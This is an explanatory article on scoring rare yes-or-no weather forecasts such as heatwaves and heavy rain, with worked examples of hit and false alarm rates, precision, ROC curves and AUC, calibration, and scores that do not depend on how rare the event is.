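# Scoring yes-or-no forecasts of extreme events: the limits of AUC and the scores weighted by use

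## Yes-or-no forecasts of extreme events and how they are counted

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what then happened to find out how good they were. Many forecasts of dangerous weather concern a yes-or-no event, such as a day above 35°C, a night of frost, or more than 50 mm of rain in 24 hours. When the event is rare, the share of correct forecasts is a poor guide to their quality, so meteorologists use other rates and scores. One of the most common is AUC, which measures how well a forecast separates event days from the rest. AUC and the alternative scores start from the same few counts, and most disagreements about them concern how to use those counts.

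The summer of 2026 was the warmest on record in western Europe, and France had its hottest recorded day on 24 June, with a national average of 30.0°C, according to WMO's *Western Europe has hottest June on record* (2026). WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather and climate. In ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026), Linus Magnusson compared weekly temperatures over a box covering most of France with the forecasts made for them. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, runs one of the leading global forecasting systems. Four heatwaves stand out in the temperature record, in the weeks starting 25 May, 22 June, 6 July and 10 August. Forecasts made two weeks ahead predicted the timing of the first three but missed the one in August.

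Three out of four is only part of a score, because it leaves out the times when a forecast pointed to a heatwave that never came. The same forecasts were also too warm for a while between the May and June heatwaves, when they missed a cold break. Whether that was a false alarm depends on how warm a forecast must be to count as a forecast of a heatwave, and Magnusson's comparison did not need such a threshold. Four events are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.19 to 0.99. Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, treats this as a general problem, since rarer events provide fewer cases and make any measure of forecast quality less certain.

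### What counts as the event, and what counts as forecasting it

Counting forecasts of an extreme event requires a definition of the event. Magnusson (2026), in *Prediction of Hot and cold extremes*, listed the choices for temperature: how long the heat must last, how large an area it must cover, and whether to measure its level as a departure from normal, a percentile or heat stress on the body.

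These choices can change how a forecast is judged. ECMWF's case study of the May heatwave used the average temperature over three days in a small box around London's Heathrow airport. It found no predictability at the sub-seasonal range, roughly two to six weeks ahead, and a signal that emerged about 12 days before the event. Magnusson (2026), in *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026*, used the temperature at a single hour in the same box and reported a warmer-than-normal signal as early as 15 days ahead. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different quantities, but neither defines "signal" precisely enough to score.

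Counting yes-or-no forecasts requires two thresholds. A day counts as an event if the observed temperature exceeds the event threshold, for example 35°C. A user acts, or a weather service issues a warning, if the forecast value exceeds the decision threshold. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for the two, calls the event threshold the "target threshold", and varies the decision threshold while keeping the event fixed.

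The threshold that defines the event and the forecast value that triggers action should often be different numbers. In an example from WMO's *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014), the event is a minimum temperature below freezing. The forecast was above 0°C on about half of the freezing nights, and when it was around +1°C, the night more often than not turned out to be freezing. A grower who fears frost would therefore do well to act on a forecast of +1°C, although the event threshold is 0°C.

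Thresholds for heat events can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is the same everywhere. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, sets its heat warning levels at daily mean temperatures above 25°C and 27°C for three consecutive days. Pic and colleagues note that using the same levels nationwide assumes that heat does the same harm all over the country. A relative threshold is based on the local record, such as the 99th percentile of temperature for that place and time of year. The argument for relative thresholds is that people and buildings are adapted to their local climate, and 30°C in July is ordinary in Seville but exceptional in Edinburgh.

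The choice of threshold also affects the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the event happens. With a 99th-percentile threshold, the base rate is 1% everywhere over the years used to calculate the percentile, though later years will exceed the threshold more often in a warming climate. With a fixed threshold of 35°C, the base rate might be 10% in one city and zero in another.

### Ensembles and climatology

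Most modern forecasts use an ensemble, a set of model runs from slightly different starting points, whose spread gives a probability. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* describes an ensemble of 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control run, reaching 15 days ahead. If 10 of the 51 runs exceed the event threshold, the simplest estimate of the probability is about 20%. The decision threshold is then also a probability, and a user might act at 20% or wait for 60%. This is why Magnusson answers the question "What is a false alarm?" by asking for both an event threshold and a probability threshold.

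The other way to use an ensemble is to average it, as was done in the French comparison, and this affects how to interpret the August miss. Far ahead, the members' forecasts differ, and their average drifts back towards ordinary temperatures even if some of them contain a severe heatwave. The mean can therefore show nothing unusual when there is a 10% or 20% chance of extreme heat, which some users would want to know about.

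Forecasts are also compared with a baseline, usually climatology, the long-run record for a place and season. For an event at the 99th percentile, the climatological forecast is a 1% probability every day, or "no" every day if the forecast must be yes or no. This baseline takes no skill to produce, but it can score very well on a poorly chosen measure, as the next part shows.

Weather centres keep a second kind of climatology, which they build by running the current model on past dates. They use it to judge a forecast against what the model usually produces. ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate* describes a set of 20 years, nine runs and 11 members, which gives 1,980 values for each place, season and lead time. The hottest 1% is about 20 values. Magnusson reports that ECMWF's physics-based model has long underestimated the highest temperatures in heatwaves. Its raw forecasts would therefore exceed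 35°C too rarely. Comparing the forecast with the model's percentiles and the observation with observed percentiles removes much of this error, provided the bias is similar from one hot spell to the next.

### The two-by-two table

Once both thresholds are fixed, each case has one of four outcomes. A hit is an event that was forecast, and a miss is an event that was not. A false alarm is a forecast event that did not occur, and a correct negative is a case where no event was forecast and none occurred. The other measures in this section are all calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

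The running example uses two invented forecast systems that cover the same 10,000 days, of which 100 are extreme. System A flags 120 days, including 60 of the extreme ones. System B flags 2,070 days, including 90 of the extreme ones. Neither system ranks the days within its flagged or unflagged group.

| | Calculation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | a | 60 | 90 |
| False alarms | b | 60 | 1,980 |
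| Misses | c | 40 | 10 |
| Correct negatives | d | 9,840 | 7,920 |
| Base rate | (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hit rate | a / (a + c) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate | b / (b + d) | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Precision | a / (a + b) | 0.50 | 0.043 |

The hit rate, called recall or sensitivity in other fields, is the share of events that the system forecast. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events that it wrongly forecast as events. Precision is the share of days with a warning that turned out extreme. Its denominator depends on the forecasts, while the denominators of the other two depend only on what happened.

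The base rate connects the two viewpoints. If p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

System B has a false alarm rate of 0.20 on 9,900 ordinary days, which yields 1,980 false alarms against 90 hits, so its precision is 0.043. If 30% of days were extreme and B kept the same hit rate and false alarm rate, its precision would be about 0.66.

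The table also shows the problem with scoring forecasts by the percentage that are correct. Sergeant John Finley issued twice-daily tornado forecasts for regions east of the Rocky Mountains and reported in 1884 that 96.6% of them were correct. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) recounts a reply from the same year, which pointed out that forecasting no tornado every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley's forecasts had real skill. They caught 28 of 51 tornado cases, while a constant forecast of no tornado would have caught none. Similarly, System A is right on 99.0% of days, the same percentage as a forecast of "no" every day.

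The false alarm *rate* and the false alarm *ratio* are often confused, and both are abbreviated FAR. The rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of non-events. The ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings, so it equals one minus precision. Finley's data had 72 false alarms. Dividing by the 2,752 cases without a tornado gives a false alarm rate of 0.026, and dividing by the 100 tornado forecasts gives a false alarm ratio of 0.72.

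Specialists also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on US tornado warnings, gave the national "false alarm rate" for 2003 as 0.76, meaning that only one warning in four came true. That figure is a false alarm ratio, because it is a share of the warnings issued. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) corrected the error and reported a survey of American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007, in which 10 of the 26 articles that used the terms used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Readers should therefore check the denominator of any reported "false alarm rate".

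The denominator of the true false alarm rate includes correct negatives, which are hard to count. WMO points out that where weather stations are sparse, "no report" may mean a quiet day or an event that nobody recorded. The count also depends on which days the analyst includes. Adding 10,000 winter days on which extreme heat was neither forecast nor observed would lower System B's false alarm rate from 0.20 to about 0.10 without changing its hit rate, its precision or its usefulness in summer.

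False alarms are also easy to leave out. A review that starts from famous heatwaves will find only hits and misses, because it includes only cases where the event happened. Magnusson examined seven real temperature extremes and one false alarm, a cold spell forecast for late January 2026. These cases help in studying how forecasts evolve, but they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate, which also requires all the days without an extreme.

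### Discrimination and calibration

Each table describes a forecast at one decision threshold, so changing the threshold gives another table. WMO worked through an example from Madagascar, where a regional centre in Pretoria had graded the risk of more than 50 mm of rain in 24 hours as low, medium or high. The example had 211 cases and 50 events.

| Warn when the risk is at least | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
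|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 34 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Medium | 31 | 18 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| High | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The forecasts and the weather are the same in all three rows. A stricter threshold reduces both false alarms and hits, so the best row depends on who is using the warning. At every threshold, though, the hit rate is well above the false alarm rate, so the risk grades carry information about which days will be wet. A forecast's ability to give higher values before events than before non-events is called discrimination. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and AUC is the area under it.

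Calibration, which meteorologists often call reliability, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Forecasts of 30% are calibrated if the event happens on 30% of the days that receive them. If it happens on 40% of those days, the forecast probabilities were too low. A single forecast can't be right or wrong in this sense, so measuring calibration takes a large sample, and a very large one for rare events.

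A forecast can have calibration or discrimination without the other. A climatological forecast of 1% every day is calibrated over the long run but has no discrimination. Halving all the probabilities from a well-calibrated ensemble leaves the order of the days, and so the discrimination, unchanged, but every stated risk is then half what it should be. Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor discrimination. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site from an international working group on the subject, notes that a biased forecast may still have a good ROC curve and that recalibration may improve the forecast. The site therefore treats the ROC curve as a measure of *potential* usefulness. Users who take the stated probabilities at face value don't get the benefit until someone recalibrates the forecast.

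Systems A and B only flag days, but their records can be used to turn the flags into probabilities. Of A's 120 flagged days, 60 were extreme, so a flag from A means a probability of 50%. Of its 9,880 unflagged days, 40 were extreme, which gives 0.4%. The same calculation for B gives 4.3% on flagged days and 0.13% on the others. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated on these 10,000 days by construction, but their reliability on new days would depend on how well the record represents those days.

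So a flag from A raises the risk to 50 times the base rate, and a flag from B raises it to a little over four times. Unflagged days are less risky under B, where about one in 790 turns out extreme, compared with one in 250 under A. Switching from A to B would catch 30 more extreme days and add 1,920 false alarms, or 64 for each extra day caught.

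## What AUC measures and what it leaves out

Users of the warnings can differ on whether catching one more extreme day is worth 64 more false alarms. People can rank forecasts by AUC without answering that question, because AUC covers every decision threshold at once. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, where ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic" or, in much of meteorology, "relative operating characteristic".

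### Drawing the curve

Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, drew the curve for a data set of twelve cases, six of them events. The forecast takes seven values, numbered here from 1 (lowest) to 7.

| Forecast value | Events | Non-events | Hit rate when acting at this value or above | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 2/6 | 0 |
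| 5 | 2 | 1 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every forecast, so the user never acts and both rates are zero. As the threshold drops one value at a time, each event it passes moves the curve up by a sixth, and each non-event moves it right by a sixth. Where events and non-events share a value, as at 5 and 4, the curve moves diagonally in a straight line. It ends in the top right corner, where the user acts every time.

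A user can achieve any point on the curve's straight lines, on average, by deciding at random whether to act on some forecasts. For example, a user who always acts at 5 or above and tosses a coin at 4 will on average land halfway between the table's rows for 4 and 5.

A perfect forecast gives a curve that runs up the left edge and along the top, with an area of 1 under it. If the forecast is unrelated to the weather, the hit rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, so the curve is the diagonal and the area is 0.5.

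### Why the area is a ranking probability

AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(X₁ > X₀) + ½ P(X₁ = X₀),

where X₁ is the forecast for the event and X₀ the forecast for the non-event.

The two definitions agree because the area can be cut into one vertical strip for each non-event, each a sixth wide in the example. A strip's height is the share of events with a higher forecast than that non-event, plus half the share with the same forecast. (If several non-events have the same forecast, this is the average height of their strips.) The areas of the strips therefore add up to the share of pairs that the forecast ranks correctly, with ties counted as half.

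The non-event at value 5 has two events above it and two level with it, and ties count half, so it scores 3. The two at value 4 score 4.5 each, the two at value 3 score 5 each, and the one at value 1 scores 6. The total is 28 for 36 pairs, so AUC is 0.778. The 28 is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. In psychologists' two-alternative forced-choice experiments, an observer gets one case with a signal and one without and has to say which is which. The probability of a correct answer equals AUC.

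In a talk also titled *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, Gneiting, Vogel and Walz (2019) used 5,449 ECMWF forecasts of whether it would rain in the West Sahel within a 24-hour period. The AUC was 0.77, so in a randomly chosen pair of one wet case and one dry case, the wet case had the higher forecast probability about 77% of the time, counting ties as half.

AUC is calculated from pairs of days, one with the event and one without, so a single day has no AUC. Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2019) note in *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* that AUC therefore can't be written as an average over individual forecasts, as many other scores can. This means a weather service can't look up how much one missed heatwave contributed to its AUC.

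### The two example systems

Systems A and B only flag days, so each has one point on its curve besides the two corners. Joining the three points and adding up the area underneath gives

AUC = (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2.

The AUC is (1 + 0.60 − 0.006) / 2 = 0.797 for A and (1 + 0.90 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.85 for B, so B is the better system by this measure.

| Share of event/non-event pairs | System A | System B |
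|---|---|---|
| Event day ranked higher | 0.596 | 0.720 |
| Tied | 0.401 | 0.260 |
| Event day ranked lower | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| AUC | 0.797 | 0.850 |

B ranks pairs in the wrong order about eight times as often as A. B still has the higher AUC because A fails to flag 40 extreme days. Those days tie with thousands of unflagged ordinary days, and each tie counts as only half a correct ranking.

Weather centres often rescale AUC so that a forecast without skill scores zero. *Relative Operating Characteristics (ROC)*, a page of ECMWF's user guide, defines the ROC skill score as 2(AUC − 0.5), which runs from −1 to 1. With a single decision threshold, this equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.594 for A and 0.70 for B. Meteorologists call this difference the Hanssen–Kuipers score. *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, an earlier version of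 WMO's rules, describes it as the deterministic equivalent of the area under the ROC curve.

The same ECMWF page explains an AUC of 0.5 as "as many Hits as False Alarms", which is true of the rates but not of the counts. When 1% of days are extreme, a forecast with equal hit and false alarm rates produces 99 false alarms for every hit.

A climatological forecast can have an AUC above 0.5. In the West Sahel data, a forecast built only from past records reached 0.71. A constant probability would have scored 0.5, so the difference must come from variation in the climatological probabilities, which rank wetter places and times above drier ones. An AUC of 0.77 is less impressive when compared with 0.71 than with 0.5. Defining the event by a local and seasonal percentile largely removes this effect, because the base rate is then about the same everywhere.

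Verbal grades for AUC need the same caution. Gneiting and Vogel propose calling values from 0.75 to 0.85 "substantial" and values from 0.85 to 0.95 "strong". The Met Office's *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)*, a guide to its seasonal forecasts, describes values of 0.7 and above as relatively good and values below 0.6 as little better than guesswork. Neither scale refers to a particular decision, so a "substantial" forecast may still be useless to someone who can tolerate few false alarms.

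### Where AUC came from and who relies on it

ROC analysis comes from signal detection. Siegert and colleagues describe the original problem as one in which a receiver uses an adjustable threshold to reconstruct a high-or-low signal from a noisy channel. If the threshold is too low, the receiver mistakes noise for signal, and if it is too high, the receiver misses real signals. Psychologists adopted the method for experiments on perception, and the Australian meteorologist Ian Mason brought it into weather forecasting in 1982. Gneiting and Vogel counted fewer than 50 papers a year using ROC curves across all the sciences up to 1990, and nearly 8,000 in 2017.

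The WMO manual for forecasting centres (WMO 2023, updated in 2024) requires global centres to report the ROC curve and its area, AUC, for seasonal forecasts of temperature and rainfall. For large regions, they must also supply reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequencies against stated probabilities. At individual grid points, the manual requires only ROC as a check on probability forecasts. A centre can therefore comply without showing whether its probabilities are right at any particular place.

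The events in these rules are seasons in the warmest, middle or coolest third of the record, or the wettest, middle or driest third, so they have a base rate of about one in three and are not extremes. For shorter-range ensemble forecasts, WMO requires a different probability score, which assesses the whole forecast distribution. The ROC curve is one of several measures that lead centres calculate for these forecasts, along with reliability diagrams and a measure of economic value.

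ECMWF uses AUC for fairly rare events. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a supplementary headline score for severe weather. The score measures how well the Extreme Forecast Index identifies, four days ahead, days when the wind at a station exceeds the 95th percentile of the local record. The index measures how far the ensemble departs from the model's own climatology. AUC suits it well because the index ranks forecasts without giving probabilities that would need calibration. ECMWF also calculates the score for rainfall and temperature, and it is highest for temperature. For the risk that a tropical cyclone will pass nearby, Haiden and colleagues add a modified curve that replaces the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio, so that correct forecasts of no cyclone no longer count.

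In *Advancing Heatwave Forecasting via Distribution Informed-Graph Neural Networks (DI-GNNs)*, Chishtie, Brunet and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on data from weather stations in British Columbia. They reported AUC among other scores and called it "a robust metric". They mainly criticised the use of the percentage of correct forecasts. An earlier heatwave model had been right 94.1% of the time but had caught only 58.5% of heatwave days. AUC improves on that measure because a forecast that always says "no" scores 0.5 however rare the event is.

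### Dominance and crossing curves

A major argument for AUC is that calculating it doesn't require choosing a decision threshold. A forecasting centre rarely knows the thresholds of all its users. In the Met Office guide's example of seasonal forecasts for North America, acting whenever the chance of unusual warmth exceeded 40% would give a hit rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 15%. The ROC curve shows both rates at every threshold. AUC also isolates discrimination, which is usually harder to repair than calibration.

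One ROC curve dominates another if its hit rate is at least as high at every false alarm rate, and higher at one or more. Whatever users do with the lower forecast, they could get at least as many hits from the upper one for the same number of false alarms, provided they know where to set the threshold. If that forecast is calibrated, someone who should act when the risk exceeds 30% can act when the forecast exceeds 30%.

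Pic and colleagues cite a theorem that makes this exact. It uses Murphy curves, which plot the average penalty for wrong decisions at each decision threshold when users take the stated probabilities at face value. If two forecasts are calibrated, one's ROC curve is nowhere below the other's exactly when its Murphy curve is nowhere above the other's. The forecast with the better ROC curve is then at least as good for every user.

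Dominance implies a larger area, but the converse is false. When the curves cross, as they do for A and B, the better forecast depends on the user. A user who can tolerate only 60 false alarms in the 10,000 days can act on every flag from A and catch 60 extreme days. With B, the same user would have to act on a random 3% of the flags and would catch about three. A user who must catch 90 of the 100 extreme days would do better with B, which produces 1,980 false alarms. With A, that user would have to act on every flag and on three-quarters of the unflagged days, which would produce 7,440 false alarms.

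The two curves cross at a false alarm rate of about 0.15, or roughly 1,440 false alarms. A is better to the left of that point and B to the right. B has the higher AUC only because it gains more area on the right than it loses on the left. Adding the two sides together implies an unstated judgement about how much misses matter relative to false alarms.

### Dents and the concave hull

The curve for the twelve cases bends upwards at one point because the event became less frequent as the forecast rose from 2 to 3. The only case with a forecast of 2 was an event, while both cases with a forecast of 3 were non-events. Gneiting and Vogel proved that a ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, if and only if the frequency of the event never falls as the forecast rises. Without that property, it makes little sense to act only when the forecast is above a threshold, because some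 forecasts below the threshold would go with a higher risk than some above it.

The concave hull is the shape a string would make if stretched over the top of the curve, bridging the dent. A standard algorithm produces the hull by merging neighbouring forecast values whose event frequencies are in the wrong order. Here it merges values 2, 3 and 4 into one group with two events in six cases, which raises AUC from 0.778 to 0.806. Pic and colleagues compare forecasts by their hulls because they argue that the comparison should reflect the best users could get from each forecast.

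Any gain in AUC from the algorithm calls for caution, because the algorithm is fitted to the same cases it helps to score and can never lower AUC on them. In this example, a single event caused the whole dent. Gneiting and colleagues call the gain a "free lunch" but note that noise makes dents inevitable. In their much larger West Sahel sample, the hull added no more than about 0.01 to any forecast's AUC. With few extremes, a bigger gain might be mostly luck.

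### Blindness to calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged, such as halving the probabilities, squaring them or replacing them with their ranks. Gneiting and Vogel showed that one can reconstruct the full relationship between forecasts and events from the ROC curve, the base rate and a record of how often the forecaster issued each value. The curve alone therefore omits how rare the event is and which numbers the forecaster attached to the ranking.

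The forecast probabilities matter to anyone who acts on them. Suppose System A's operators halved them, issuing 25% instead of 50% on flagged days and 0.2% instead of 0.4% on the rest. The AUC would still be 0.797, but a user who should act when the probability is above 30% would never act. With the original probabilities, that user would have been ready for 60 of the 100 extreme days.

Unlike AUC, the Brier score changes when A's probabilities are halved. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement in the Brier score over a reference forecast. With a constant 1% forecast as the reference, A's skill score falls from 0.29 to 0.22.

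Siegert and colleagues found that the choice between AUC and the Brier skill score can reverse a ranking on real data. They compared two forecasts of whether the next day's temperature in Hannover would exceed a given departure from normal. One came from a 15-member ensemble, and the other from a statistical model that multiplied today's departure by 0.72 and added random noise. For thresholds near the 20th percentile, the raw ensemble scored clearly worse than the statistical model on the Brier skill score and barely beat a constant forecast. It scored much better than the statistical model on AUC because it ranked the days well by risk, even though its probabilities were badly off.

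The same study shows that AUC responds to some biases. Siegert and colleagues corrected the ensemble for errors that varied with the season and widened its spread, and AUC went up. A seasonal correction changes how a January day ranks against a July day, so it is not a single increasing transformation of all the forecasts. AUC is unaffected only by errors that preserve the order of the forecasts across the whole sample.

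### Recalibration and its limits

Defenders of AUC can reply that recalibration would fix this by relabelling A's "25%" flags as 50%. Gneiting and colleagues also treat AUC as a measure of a forecast's potential, so they recommend showing reliability diagrams and Murphy curves next to the ROC curve.

The reply works well for common events with a long record. For a developer choosing which of two models to build on, the one that ranks days better may well be the right choice even if its raw probabilities are poor. The reply is weaker for extremes, because recalibration needs past cases and extremes are rare. System A's 50% comes from 60 extreme days among 120 flagged days, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59% if the days are independent. Collecting those cases took 10,000 days, or 27 years, of daily forecasts. With 1,000 days and the same proportions, there would be six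 extreme days among 12 flagged days, and the interval would be about 21% to 79%. The user with a 30% threshold could not tell whether a flag was a reason to act. Hot days also come in runs, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

Running the current model on past dates lengthens the record. Siegert and colleagues had such an archive going back to 1979, but at the highest thresholds their confidence intervals for the Brier skill score were still too wide to distinguish the forecasts. They also note that places with no weather station have nothing to calibrate against, and that as the climate changes, a correction learned from past summers may not suit hotter ones. They say how to adapt it "can only be guessed".

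## Whether a score should depend on how rare the event is

A warming climate also changes how often a fixed event threshold is exceeded, and AUC doesn't reflect this change. Suppose Systems A and B keep their hit rates and false alarm rates while the base rate rises from 1% to 10%. Their ROC curves don't change, so AUC stays at 0.797 for A and 0.85 for B. Precision rises from 0.50 to 0.92 for A and from 0.043 to 0.33 for B.

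The base rate also changes the trade between the two systems. The 64 extra false alarms for each extra extreme day that B catches become about six at a base rate of 10% and about 650 at 0.1%. Someone could sensibly choose B at 10% and A at 0.1%, but AUC puts B ahead by the same margin in both cases. The objection to AUC is that it leaves out the base rate, which the choice depends on.

### The case for leaving the base rate out

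*Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) gives the fullest defence of scores that don't depend on how rare the event is. It argues that forecasters can't control how many extreme days occur, so that number shouldn't affect the assessment of their skill. It compares this with medical screening, where a test detects the same share of the people who have a disease however many people catch it.

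The argument treats the events and the non-events as two separate samples. The events give an estimate of the hit rate and the non-events an estimate of the false alarm rate, whatever the size of each sample. These two rates and the two sample sizes determine the two-by-two table. A score that doesn't depend on the sample sizes must therefore be a function of the hit rate and false alarm rate alone, which is how Ferro and Stephenson define base-rate independence. AUC meets this definition because the ROC curve plots only these two rates.

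Their invented example shows why a forecasting centre would want this property. A system has a hit rate of 0.55 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, and the base rate rises from 10% in one period to 30% in the next. Precision rises from 0.55 to 0.83 although the system is unchanged. In a second version, the system's hit rate also rises to 0.65 and its false alarm rate to 0.15, and precision in the later period is 0.65, still higher than at the start. Someone following only precision could not separate the change in the forecasts from the change in the weather.

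Comparisons between places have the same problem. If the event is a day above 35°C, warnings in a hot city will usually have higher precision than warnings in a cool one, even when the forecasts are equally good. A score that doesn't depend on the base rate removes that advantage.

The defence holds only if the events and non-events in each sample represent the same kinds of cases. Adding 10,000 quiet winter days to System B's record breaks this condition, because the added non-events are all easy to forecast, and it raises B's AUC from 0.85 to 0.90. Ferro and Stephenson accept that a change of season can alter skill as well as the base rate. They argue that a base-rate-independent score responds only to the change in skill, though "skill" then includes how easy the cases were.

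The argument is much weaker when the choice is between two forecasts for the same place. Both systems forecast the same weather with the same base rate, so a score that depends on the base rate gives neither an unfair advantage. If one ROC curve dominates the other, the base rate can't change which system is better. If the curves cross, the base rate determines how many false alarms come with each extra hit, which the user needs to know.

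### Rarer events are also different events

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts*, applied the defence to a large comparison. WeatherBench 2 is a public collection of past forecasts from physics-based and machine-learning models, and they used those for 2020. They considered 17 measures, eight that depend on the base rate and nine that don't, and chose the ROC skill score, the rescaled form of AUC. It doesn't depend on the base rate, and it works for both single forecasts and ensembles without having to choose a probability threshold. They noted that relative economic value requires a cost-loss ratio, which may differ between extremes.

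They then moved the event threshold from the 80th to the 99th percentile and reported that the base-rate-independent measures "change little". Their results for forecasts five days ahead support this claim less well. In the table, HRES is ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, and GraphCast is a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind.

| ROC skill score at five days | 80th percentile | 99th percentile |
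|---|---|---|
| Warm extremes, HRES | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Warm extremes, ECMWF ensemble | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Warm extremes, GraphCast | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Wet extremes, HRES | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Wet extremes, ECMWF ensemble | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Wet extremes, GraphCast | 0.43 | 0.23 |

GraphCast lost more than half of its score for warm extremes, which is consistent with base-rate independence. A base-rate-independent score is guaranteed to stay the same only if the hit rate and false alarm rate do, and here they changed. Raising the event threshold changes the event as well as its frequency. Ferro and Stephenson point out that the forecaster then has a different and usually harder task, so there is no reason to expect the same skill.

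Some measures instead rose as events became rarer. For GraphCast's forecasts of wet extremes, one minus the Brier score rose from 0.81 to 0.98, and the odds ratio skill score, which doesn't depend on the base rate, rose from 0.87 to 0.95. Zhao and colleagues rejected both as unsuitable because rarer events are often harder to predict. That is a reasonable objection, but requiring that a score not rise for rarer events is separate from requiring that it be independent of the base rate.

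It is also unclear how much their comparison of regions benefited from using a score that doesn't depend on the base rate. They calculated the percentiles separately for each grid cell from the 2020 data, so an event at the 90th percentile had a base rate of about 10% almost everywhere. Even precision, which depends on the base rate, would have been calculated at nearly the same base rate in every region. Independence from the base rate would matter much more with a fixed threshold such as 35°C.

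### Why familiar scores drift to zero or one

Meteorologists have long known that many scores become uninformative for very rare events. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, worked out why, using 6,266 Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. For each event threshold, they set the decision threshold to give as many warnings as events.

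Let p be the base rate. If the warnings had nothing to do with the weather, warnings and events would coincide by luck in a share p² of all cases. If they were perfect, the share would be p. Useful but imperfect forecasts fall in between, and Ferro used extreme-value theory to describe how. For small p,

share of cases that are hits ≈ κp^(1/η),

where κ and η are constants that depend on the forecasting system. Dividing by p gives a hit rate of κp^(1/η − 1), which shrinks towards zero as the event gets rarer whenever η is below 1. Stephenson and colleagues knew of no weather forecasting system whose hit rate had levelled off above zero.

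The limits of the other scores follow from this. Accuracy, the share of correct forecasts, tends to 1 because almost every case is a correct negative. The critical success index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, tends to 0 because hits decrease faster than errors. The Peirce score, also called the Hanssen–Kuipers score, tends to 0 because both the hit rate and the false alarm rate do. HRES and GraphCast each give a single yes-or-no forecast, for which the ROC skill score equals the Peirce score, so this effect explains part of the fall in their ROC skill scores.

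At Eskdalemuir the hit rate fell roughly as p^0.21 for the Met Office forecasts and as p^0.48 for persistence forecasts, which predict that the last six hours' rain will repeat. The next table shows what these exponents imply if κ is 1. Its last two rows give the extremal dependence index, explained below.

| Score | Forecast | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
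| Accuracy | Met Office | 0.92 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Accuracy | Persistence | 0.87 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| Critical success index | Met Office | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Critical success index | Persistence | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Peirce score | Met Office | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Peirce score | Persistence | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Extremal dependence index | Met Office | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Extremal dependence index | Persistence | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

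Someone who looked only at the critical success index might wrongly conclude that nobody can forecast the rarest rain, which was the mistake that mainly worried Stephenson and colleagues. Looking only at accuracy might lead to the opposite mistake. But the Met Office forecasts still beat persistence on the critical success index at every base rate, and the ratio between their scores grows from about two to about seven. The index's drift with the base rate is a problem for comparing event thresholds, but it isn't by itself a reason to distrust the index when both forecasts are for the same event.

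### The extremal dependence indices

Stephenson and colleagues proposed a score that settles at a useful value, the extreme dependency score:

EDS = 2 ln p / ln(pH) − 1,

where H is the hit rate. As events get rarer, it approaches 2η − 1, so it measures how quickly the hits disappear. It reached about 0.65 for the Met Office forecasts and 0.35 for persistence.

The score has a serious flaw: its formula leaves out false alarms. A forecaster who says "yes" every day has a hit rate of 1 and gets a perfect score. The score also depends on the base rate. In Ferro and Stephenson's invented example, it falls from 0.59 to 0.34 when the base rate rises and the system stays the same, while precision rises.

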